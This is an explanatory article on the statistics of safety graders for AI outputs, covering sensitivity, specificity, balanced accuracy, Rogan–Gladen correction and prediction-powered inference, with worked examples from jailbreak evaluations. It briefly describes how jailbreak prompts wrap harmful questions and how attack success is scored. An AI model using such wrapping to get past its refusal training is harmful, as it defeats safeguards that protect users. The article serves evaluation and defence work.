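# Accuracy standards and calibration data for the classifiers that grade AI outputs for safety

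## What a safety grader does and how its accuracy is measured

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model produces harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or help with a fraud. The tester collects a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, runs the model on each, and counts the harmful replies. A second program, called the grader, often decides which replies are harmful. It labels each reply harmful or safe. Some graders instead return a score, which the tester converts to a label using a threshold. The published percentage is calculated from these labels, so it includes the grader's mistakes.

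Testers measure how often a grader makes mistakes by comparing its verdicts with people's. The human verdict on an output is its gold label, and a collection of outputs with gold labels is a calibration set. Most of the terms below describe the results of that comparison. Some come from medicine, where a cheap diagnostic test likewise stands in for a more expensive diagnosis, and testers must measure how often the two differ.

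### From a prompt to a safety claim

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making audio language models refuse harmful requests. These models take spoken questions and answer in text. The researchers took harmful written questions from existing test sets, converted them with a text-to-speech program, and added a written instruction to give detailed steps. A typical question is how to make a fake bank statement. The model under test, such as Qwen2-Audio, receives the recording and writes a reply. A grader then labels the reply by whether it does, in substance, what the question asked for.

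The grader labelled 129 of Qwen2-Audio's replies to 250 harmful questions as harmful (51.6%). With the new defence switched on, it labelled 27 as harmful (10.8%). This percentage is called the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts or attempts counted as producing harmful output. From these and similar figures, Lin and colleagues conclude that their method makes models refuse harmful requests far more reliably. Nobody read all the replies, so this conclusion depends on the grader's labels.

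Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes the same chain in symbols. An attack turns a harmful question $q$ into a prompt $p$, the model $M$ returns a reply $r = M(p)$, and the grader $E$ maps the pair $(q, r)$ to a verdict $v$:

$$v = E(q, r), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{number of outputs with } v = \text{harmful}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

The grader gets $q$ and not $p$ because it has to compare the reply with what the attacker wanted. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusal training) often wraps that question in a story or code.

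Before a release, AI companies grade their models' outputs and use the scores to support claims about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies, on conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. The resulting claim is that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all safety evaluations. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post from the same month, reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for Sol. A new grader can change a score even if the model stays the same. The system card warns that policies, datasets and graders change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in older cards.

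### Why programs grade, and three ways to build one

Expert grading is slow and expensive, and evaluations have become large. The experiments in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) produced about 215,000 responses, which would take one person about 3,600 hours to label at one minute each. Careful labelling also takes more than one person, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. People therefore label a few hundred outputs, and a program labels the rest.

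The oldest graders match keywords. The one in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation* labels a response a successful jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, does not start with a block or an error message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This method is free, runs instantly and gives the same answer every time, but it marks a reply that apologises and then complies as safe, and a refusal in unlisted words as harmful. Lin and colleagues use a keyword list for a separate count of refusals. Their list includes "avoid" and "Hello!", so a working recipe that tells the reader to avoid overheating the mixture would count as a refusal.

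A dedicated classifier is a model trained only to label outputs. HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has one made by further training the open language model Llama 2 13B. The grader in the audio experiments is also a dedicated classifier, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human verdicts for the benchmark SORRY-Bench. Lin and colleagues call it an LLM judge, a term the field uses loosely. What a classifier was trained to detect matters as much as how well it detects it. Some researchers have reused toxicity and moderation filters as graders, but Mu points out that a reply can contain foul language without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be written in neutral prose.

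An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with grading instructions. It may give a single verdict or follow a more structured procedure. StrongReject first checks whether the reply is a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing it is, while JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. An LLM judge needs no training data of its own, and the tester can change the standard by editing the prompt. However, every verdict requires a model call, and the judge may refuse to process harmful text. Mu ran the prompted graders on an "uncensored" model to reduce that problem.

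Keyword matching does badly in direct comparisons. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested a rule-based grader that agreed with expert labels only 56% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two graders on 100 replies, each with a gold label set by the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the gold label on 92 replies and a keyword rule on 62. Both graders missed 13.2% of the harmful replies. The whole gap came from the safe replies, of which the keyword rule labelled 53.2% harmful and GPT-4 only 4.8%. Overall agreement combines these two kinds of error, so a tester who wants to know how a grader will affect a score needs the rate of each.

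### The confusion matrix and the measures that come from it

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many items received each combination of gold label and grader label. Lin and colleagues built one for their grader from 500 replies. The sample covered five audio models, with and without the defence, and included replies to two further kinds of attack. The annotators did not know which model had produced a reply, whether the defence was on, or how the grader had labelled it. Lin and colleagues do not report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed with each other.

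| | Grader: safe | Grader: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Human: harmful | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

If "harmful" is the positive label, the 183 harmful replies that the grader caught are true positives (TP), and the 3 it missed are false negatives (FN). The 43 safe replies it labelled harmful are false positives (FP), or false alarms, and the remaining 271 are true negatives (TN). Some papers treat a refusal as the positive case instead, which can swap true positives with true negatives and false positives with false negatives.

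| Measure | Formula | Value for this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 183/186 = 98.4% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 271/314 = 86.3% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 183/226 = 81.0% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 454/500 = 90.8% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.847 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 92.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.811 |

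Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader labels harmful. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the grader labels safe, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 13.7%. Precision is instead the share of outputs labeled harmful that truly are harmful. It is the natural measure for someone who plans to read every flagged output and wants to know what share will be false alarms.

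Youden's J runs from −1 to 1. A grader that guesses at random scores zero on average, however often it guesses "harmful", because it flags harmful and safe outputs at the same rate. Balanced accuracy gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

Cohen's kappa takes a few more steps. The grader and the humans agreed on 90.8% of the replies, but they would have agreed on many by luck. The humans labelled 37.2% of the replies harmful and the grader 45.2%. Two labellers with those habits who paid no attention to the content would both choose "harmful" on 0.372 × 0.452 = 16.8% of the replies and both choose "safe" on 0.628 × 0.548 = 34.4%, which makes 51.2% chance agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the grader covered:

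$$\kappa = \frac{0.908 - 0.512}{1 - 0.512} = 0.811$$

A grader's false negative rate depends on which replies are counted in the denominator. Lin and colleagues divide by all replies and report 3 in 500, or 0.6%. Dividing by only the harmful replies, which are the only ones a grader can miss, gives 3 in 186, or 1.6%. The difference matters little here because both rates are small. But if 5% of the outputs in a set were harmful, a grader that labelled everything safe would have a false negative rate of 5% over all outputs and 100% over the harmful ones.

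All 43 false alarms had the same cause. The model refused clearly and then added harmless related material, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous or advice on prevention, and the grader reacted to the topic. This grader errs mostly towards calling things harmful, although its three misses contradict Lin and colleagues' description of the bias as "strictly one-sided".

### Why plain accuracy misleads

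If 5% of a model's outputs are harmful, a grader that labels every output "safe" is 95% accurate, but its sensitivity, Youden's J and Cohen's kappa are all zero.

If the grader from the audio experiments kept the same sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, it would catch about 49 of the harmful outputs and raise about 130 false alarms among the 950 safe ones. Its error rates may not stay the same on new outputs, however.

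| | Audio grader, 37% harmful (measured) | Same grader, 5% harmful (calculated) | Always "safe", 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 81.0% | 27.4% | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.811 | 0.381 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0 |

The grader that labels every output safe has higher accuracy than the one that finds nearly every harmful output. Kappa ranks the second grader higher, but kappa and precision both fall sharply as harmful outputs get rarer, even though the grader itself hasn't changed. A grader with a kappa of 0.81 in a paper will therefore have a much lower kappa on a test where harmful outputs are rare.

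Mu found a milder version of this in real data. One of the two test sets holds 330 replies, with all outright refusals removed, of which human labellers judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. The LLM judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, compared with 77.9% for labelling every reply "safe". Its precision was 64.7%. The published figures imply that the judge caught 55 of the 73 harmful replies and raised 30 false alarms, so about one in three of the replies it labelled successful jailbreaks was a false alarm.

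### The case for balanced accuracy

Testers must often choose among several candidate graders. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, that they should pick the one with the highest balanced accuracy. They want a single measure that does not change with the share of harmful outputs in the calibration set, keeps its meaning if someone swaps which label is "positive", and counts errors on both classes. Accuracy changes with the share of harmful outputs. Precision does too, and its meaning also changes when the labels are swapped. F1, a popular average of precision and sensitivity, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it leaves out true negatives. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the two classes, so swapping the labels does not affect it, but it still changes with the share of harmful outputs.

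Their central argument is a short piece of algebra about what a grader does to a comparison between models. Let $x$ be the true share of harmful outputs and $y$ the share that the grader reports. Harmful outputs enter $y$ at the rate of the grader's sensitivity, and safe outputs at the rate of its false alarms:

$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity}) \cdot (1 - x)$$

If two models differ in their true rates by $\Delta x$, subtracting one such equation from the other gives

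$$\Delta y = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$$

A grader therefore multiplies real differences between models by J. With the audio grader's J of 0.847, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models shows up as about 8.5. If J is zero, every model gets the same expected score. Solving the same equation for $x$ is the starting point for correcting a score. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues prefer it for reporting because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read.

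They also reject kappa because it measures how consistently two labellers agree, whereas a tester with known ground truth wants to measure correctness. That is a fair objection when the ground truth is known, but in safety grading the "ground truth" is a human opinion. The three experts in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* agreed with one another 93% of the time, and Mu deliberately writes "agreement" instead of "correctness" because the human labels may be noisy. Their better objection, which the table above also supports, is that kappa falls when one class is rare.

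Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two cases from Meta's proprietary data. In the safety case, a calibration set of 1,000 outputs contains 83 violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%), F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). In the second case, which concerns whether replies follow a required format, 200 of 1,000 outputs are positive and both judges perform poorly. A finds 50 with 20 false alarms, and B finds 40 with none. A again scores higher on balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%.

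The second verdict is doubtful because a test's ability to tell two models apart depends on sampling noise as well as the shrinkage factor, and false alarms add to that noise. On $n$ outputs the standard error of a measured rate $y$ is $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$, so the power to separate two models with similar rates increases with $J / \sqrt{y(1-y)}$. If the models under test violate about as often as the calibration set does, that ratio is nearly equal in the safety case, at 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. In the format case it is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so B would rank models better despite its lower balanced accuracy, because it never raises a false alarm.

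How often this matters is an empirical question, and the simulation by Collot and colleagues goes some way towards answering it, since it includes the noise. They generated 100,000 scenarios, each with five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50% and three judges with random error rates. In each scenario they checked which judge ordered the models most correctly, pair by pair, and whether a given measure, computed on a simulated calibration set, would have picked that judge. Balanced accuracy picked it 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7%, accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. When harmful outputs were very rare in the calibration set, between 0.5% and 5%, the ranking quality lost by relying on accuracy more than doubled compared with a balanced set, while the loss for balanced accuracy rose only slightly. More labels helped every measure up to about 1,000 to 2,000, and little after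 that. (The main text describes 200 outputs per model and 800 gold labels; the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.)

The order of the measures is believable, but the size of the gaps between them is not a reliable guide to practice. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges are worse than guessing. A tester choosing between real graders is usually comparing close values of J, such as 0.82 and 0.85, and the simulation is little help with that choice.

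Collot and colleagues list further limits. The algebra assumes that a grader has the same error rates on every model in the comparison. LLM judges sometimes favour outputs from themselves or from related models, in which case each model has its own line from $x$ to $y$ and the subtraction no longer works, however high the J. A single number also cannot show how a grader's errors divide between misses and false alarms, and a team looking for rare catastrophic outputs may accept many false alarms for a little more sensitivity. Balanced accuracy is therefore a good default for ranking candidate graders, reported alongside sensitivity and specificity. Those two numbers are also needed to work out the effect of grader errors on a particular score.

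### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two senses in this literature. In the sense used so far, calibrating a grader means checking it against gold labels to measure its error rates.

Setting a threshold is part of the same activity. A grader that returns a score needs one (the published threshold for JADES is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), and raising it lowers sensitivity and increases specificity. The grader's ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and J is the height of a point on that curve above the diagonal that represents guessing. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold where J is largest, and using separate labelled data to choose it. Tuning the threshold and measuring the error rates on the same outputs will make the error rates look better than they are.

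A grader has good probability calibration if the probabilities it assigns match how often outputs are actually harmful. For example, of the outputs it gives a 90% chance of being harmful, about 90% should be harmful, and the same should hold at every other level. This matters when a tester averages the scores instead of counting labels, or sends uncertain cases to a human. Collot and colleagues mention the Kuiper statistic as the relevant check for averaged scores. It measures how far the stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies across the whole range.

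A grader can separate harmful outputs from safe ones well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. On a test where 5% of outputs are harmful, a grader that gives every output a 5% chance of being harmful has perfect probability calibration, but its J is zero. Another grader might sort harmful outputs from safe ones almost without error but assign only 60% confidence to every verdict, far below its actual accuracy.

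## How grader errors distort a safety score and how to correct it

A tester who knows how often a grader misses harm and how often it raises false alarms can estimate the true score from the reported one. The algebra takes one line, but it is hard to measure the error rates precisely enough and to make sure that rates measured on one set of outputs apply to another.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

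Let $\theta$ be the harmful-output rate, the true share of a model's outputs on a given test that are harmful, and let $p$ be the share that the grader labels harmful. The equation that Collot and colleagues used to compare graders links the two:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

The audio grader that Lin and colleagues checked against 500 human verdicts had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. With those rates, a model that never produced anything harmful would still score 13.7% on average. A model whose outputs were harmful 5% of the time would score 17.9%, and one whose outputs were harmful 50% of the time would score 56.0%. When the true rate is close to 100%, the score is slightly too low, because few safe outputs remain to cause false alarms. A model that was always harmful would score 98.4%.

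The two kinds of error cancel when

$$\theta = \frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{(1 - \text{specificity}) + (1 - \text{sensitivity})}$$

The audio grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is 89%, which is its balance point. Lin and colleagues argue that their attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones because the grader overestimates risk. That holds on average for any true rate below 89%, which covers most realistic cases. But a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% has a balance point of 4.8%, so it would understate the harm in any model with a true rate above that.

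### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{p - \text{false positive rate}}{J}$$

The numerator subtracts the score that a harmless model would get. Dividing by Youden's J then undoes the shrinkage that the grader's errors cause. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to help epidemiologists estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The positive label in that paper is a correct answer instead of a harmful one, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change the method.

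Suppose the audio grader labels 20% of a new model's outputs harmful. The corrected rate is (0.200 − 0.137) / 0.847, or 7.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the outputs labeled harmful would be false alarms.

The same correction can be applied to the main result from Lin and colleagues. Without the defence, the grader labelled 51.6% of Qwen2-Audio's replies harmful, which corrects to 44.8%. With the defence, it labelled 10.8% harmful, which corrects to −3.4%. A negative rate is impossible, and the usual practice is to report zero. The corrected rate is negative because a harmless model would produce about 34 false alarms in 250 replies, and the grader flagged only 27. Chance could explain a shortfall of that size, or the grader may raise fewer false alarms on the defended model's replies than it did on the mixed sample of 500. In either case, it is sensible to conclude only that the defended model's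 rate is too low for this grader to distinguish from zero.

### Why multiplying by precision gives a different answer

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision. If 81.0% of flagged outputs are harmful, this corrects a reported rate of 20% to 16.2%, which is more than twice the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same 500 labels.

The gap arises because precision depends on the share of harmful replies, which was 37% in the calibration set. If only 7.4% of the new model's outputs are harmful, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity has a precision of about 37%. Multiplying the 20% of outputs it flags by that precision gives the 7.3% that are both harmful and flagged. Testers who apply the precision measured on a calibration set with a higher share of harmful outputs will therefore overstate the harm in a safer model.

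Multiplying by precision also ignores harm that the grader missed. A fuller correction accounts for it using the share of "safe" labels that were wrong (3 in 274 for the audio grader). This raises the estimate to 17.1%, further from 7.4%, because that share, like precision, depends on how common harm was in the calibration set.

According to Lee and colleagues, the precision-type correction assumes that outputs with the same grader label are equally likely to be harmful in the calibration and test sets. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs are the same in both sets. They simulated a test set where half the outputs were positive and varied the positive share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the precision-type correction was biased whenever the two shares differed.

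That simulation held the grader's error rates fixed, so it was bound to favour Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because testers use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but they concede that length, style or the type of prompt could make the error rates differ between the sets. For example, all of the audio grader's false alarms were refusals that went on to add harmless related material, so its specificity should be higher on a model that refuses in one sentence.

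### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected rate carries uncertainty from two samples: the outputs in the test and the human-labelled outputs in the calibration set. Let $n$ be the number of test outputs, $m_0$ the number of calibration outputs that people labelled safe, and $m_1$ the number they labelled harmful. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

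The first term is sampling noise in the test. The second and third come from not knowing the specificity and sensitivity exactly. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Lee and colleagues use a refined confidence interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease surveys. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error-rate estimate, and about two of each to the test results, then shifts the centre of the interval slightly. The additions matter most for small calibration sets. For example, if a grader catches all eight harmful outputs in its calibration set, the plain formula treats its sensitivity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

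For a reported 20% on 1,000 outputs, the refined interval for the audio grader runs from 2.0% to 12.3%, or about 5.1 points either side of its centre. Uncertainty about specificity contributes two-thirds of the variance and test sampling the other third. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes almost nothing, because so few of the outputs are harmful. Grading more outputs is cheap but would not help much, because the interval would still extend 4.2 points each way even with an unlimited number. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 17.5% to 22.5% and exclude the corrected estimate.

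Since the two error rates contribute so unequally, a tester can narrow the interval by choosing how many labels of each class to collect. Lee and colleagues show that, for a reasonably accurate judge, the best split is close to

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{1 - \text{sensitivity}}}$$

The tester starts with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each class, and uses it to estimate both error rates. The tester then puts these and the reported rate into the formula and collects the remaining labels in the resulting proportion. For the audio grader and a reported 20%, the ratio is almost 12 safe outputs to each harmful one. With 500 labels, that means about 460 safe and 40 harmful, whereas Lin and colleagues had 314 and 186. If the error rates came out the same, the half-width would fall from 5.1 points to about 4.7. The formula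 uses the reported rate in place of the unknown true rate. This is a poor substitute when most flags are false alarms, but the width changes little near the best split. The split is also hard to achieve in practice, because nobody knows which outputs are harmful until people have read them.

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in simulation, with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration labels and a judge whose specificity was 70% and sensitivity 90%. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at the few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate between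 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate two models a few points apart.

### When human labels alone do better

A tester with 500 human labels available could apply them to a random sample of the new model's outputs and skip the grader. If the true rate is 7.4%, this would measure it to within 2.3 percentage points, less than half the corrected score's margin of error.

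Lee and colleagues work out when the grader is worth using. They assume an unlimited supply of graded outputs and a calibration set drawn at random from the same kind of outputs as the test. The corrected estimate then has the lower variance when

$$\theta(1-\theta) > \frac{(1-\theta)\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec}) + \theta\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{J^2}$$

A grader that is right 90% of the time on both classes meets this condition only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy on both classes, the range widens to about 6% to 94%, and at 99% it starts at about 1%. Below 85% accuracy, no true rate meets the condition. The audio grader needs a true rate above 17% because its specificity is weak and most outputs from a fairly safe model are safe.

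This is a problem for safety testing, where the rates of interest are often a few per cent. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, none of seven judges met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker ones. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison assumes that the human labels are used for only one evaluation. A Rogan–Gladen calibration set can in principle be reused for many models, whereas labels on one model's outputs give a direct estimate for that model alone.

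### Prediction-powered inference

Testers who do label some of a model's own outputs can still get something from the grader. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human estimate and uses the grader to adjust it for sampling luck:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the human-labelled outputs that people judged harmful, $p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of those outputs that the grader flags, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the share it flags in the large set without human labels. If the grader flags a larger share of the large set than of the labelled one, the labelled sample probably has a slightly smaller share of harmful outputs than the large set, so the estimate moves up. The grader's bias appears in both $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{cal}}$ and cancels.

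The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the method relies on the grader. The original method fixes it at 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the value that minimizes variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this value as approximately $\theta(1-\theta)J / [p(1-p)]$ when there are many graded outputs. As J falls towards zero, so does the weight, and the method relies increasingly on the human labels. Rogan–Gladen instead divides by J, so its estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

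The table below uses the audio grader's error rates, a true rate of 7.4%, 500 human labels and another 1,000 outputs that only the grader labels.

| Method | Where the 500 labels come from | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Other models' outputs | 5.1 points |
| Human labels alone | The new model's outputs | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | The new model's outputs | 2.1 points |

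PPI++ is slightly more precise than the other two. In this example, the grader adds as much information as 130 more human labels would, and even unlimited grading would add only as much as about 220. The gain is modest because the 13.7% false positive rate obscures most of the signal when harm is rare.

PPI's weakness is that the labelled outputs must resemble those in the test. Suppose a tester used the 500 replies from the audio experiments, where the grader flagged 45.2% and people found 37.2% harmful. The original version of PPI would subtract the 8-point difference from 20%, giving 12.0%. That correction is right only if harm is about as common in the test as in those replies. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in their simulation when the calibration and test sets had different shares of positives.

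### One calibration set for several models

Evaluations often compare models, such as a new release with its predecessor. Reusing one calibration set for every model reduces the need for expensive human labels, but the Rogan–Gladen correction then assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model. Fiedler examines what happens when they differ.

Suppose models A and B both produce harmful output 10% of the time. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% on both, but its specificity is 95% on A and 85% on B, perhaps because B discusses the dangerous topic while refusing.

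| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 22.5% | 9.0 points |
| Corrected, shared specificity of 90% | 4.4% | 15.6% | 11.3 points |
| Corrected, each model's own specificity | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

The shared correction makes a false gap wider. This is no accident of the numbers. When two models share one set of error rates, the specificity term cancels in the subtraction and leaves

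$$\hat{\theta}_B - \hat{\theta}_A = \frac{p_B - p_A}{J}$$

A shared correction only multiplies the raw gap between models by 1/J, so it can't remove or reverse a false gap. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the correction doesn't help anyone who only wants to know which model is safer.

For a single model, Fiedler derives the bias from using another model's error rates. Writing $\Delta$ for the model's own rate minus the borrowed one,

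$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta\text{sensitivity} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta\text{specificity}}{J_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

When harm is rare, $1 - \theta$ is close to 1, so nearly all of the difference in specificity carries into the estimate, and dividing by J enlarges it. In the example, a 5-point error in specificity moves each estimate by 5.6 points. Differences in sensitivity have little effect at these rates.

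Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The task measures correctness rather than harm, but its answer key shows which of a judge's grades are wrong. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, led to the right answer, with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

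On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. A reader would be very confident that Qwen, the less accurate model, was better. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to show which model was better. As Fiedler notes, Greiner showed in 2003 that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can be further from the truth on average than the uncorrected figure, and this happens with graders whose J is as low as 0.09.

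PPI++ with labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the size, at 14.9 points with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler attributes such failures to poor judge quality, but the more specific cause is probably chance in which questions were used for calibration. The second judge produced almost the same overestimate, 13.7 points, and both judges used the same single random division of questions into calibration and test sets. When a grader is poor, PPI++ relies more on the human labels, so its estimate is more exposed to sampling error in those labels.

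Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) should be reasonably high for every model, and the difference in J between models should be close to zero. Both checks are sensible, and the biology data clearly failed both. But the second check can pass when it shouldn't. If specificity falls by 5 points and sensitivity rises by 5, J stays the same but the bias remains. Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this case. Mistral Large caught clearly fewer of Gemma 3's wrong answers (64%) than of Qwen's (80%), while its sensitivity differed slightly in the other direction. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a 20.8-point advantage when the true advantage was 1.2 points. In safety grading, where specificity matters most, testers should compare specificity directly and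 treat J as a secondary check.

Checking that the error rates are the same on two models requires human labels for both models' outputs, and a tester who has those could correct each model separately. Fiedler also shows that PPI becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen if it uses calibration data from another model, because the only unbiased weight is then 1/J. The choice of formula therefore matters less than whether each model has its own labels. When each model does, Fiedler's results support using PPI++, which was the best-behaved method in all four subjects.

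### Testing whether a rate lies below a limit

Some decisions need a yes or no more than an estimate. A developer might promise to release a model only if its harmful-output rate is below 10%, and would want to limit the chance of approving a model that fails this condition. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard hypothesis test to this problem. The test starts from the assumption that the model fails, and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough.

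The tester supplies a limit $\alpha$, an acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a model (usually 5%), a small set of outputs labeled by humans, and a much larger set labeled only by the grader. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the grader on the human-labelled outputs and estimate its sensitivity and false positive rate (FPR).
2. Translate the limit into the rate that the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit: $\alpha' = \text{FPR} + J\alpha$.
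3. Lower that figure by a safety margin, and certify the model if the grader's reported rate on the large set is below the result.

The margin is 1.645 standard errors for a 5% risk, and the standard error covers the same three sources of uncertainty as the interval above, calculated as if the true rate were at the limit:

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

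With the audio grader and a limit of 10%, the translated limit is 22.2%, and subtracting the margin gives a threshold of 18.6%. A model with a reported rate of 20% on 1,000 outputs does not pass, even though its corrected rate is 7.4%. It would pass with a limit of 12%. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 14.3%, only 0.6 percentage points above the 13.7% that a perfectly harmless model would score on average.

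Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong certification is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the number of graded outputs and the number of human labels in each class. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. The remainder could be large if the calibration set has only a handful of harmful outputs, and they acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose accuracy when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

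In one example from Feng and colleagues, a small language model classified offensive tweets and was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% limit. In the set of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge happened to wrongly flag 9 of the 17 correct classifications, which suggested a false positive rate of 53%. Three other sets of 25 that the paper draws for the same classifier and judge gave rates of 0%, 8% and 16%. The 53% estimate meant that the 30% limit on true errors translated to a 67% limit on errors reported by the judge. A wide safety margin lowered that threshold to about 46%, but the judge's reported rate of 44.7% was still just below it, so the classifier was wrongly certified. A test that used only the 25 human labels correctly declined to certify it. Feng and colleagues picked these examples to show disagreements between methods, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors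 happen.

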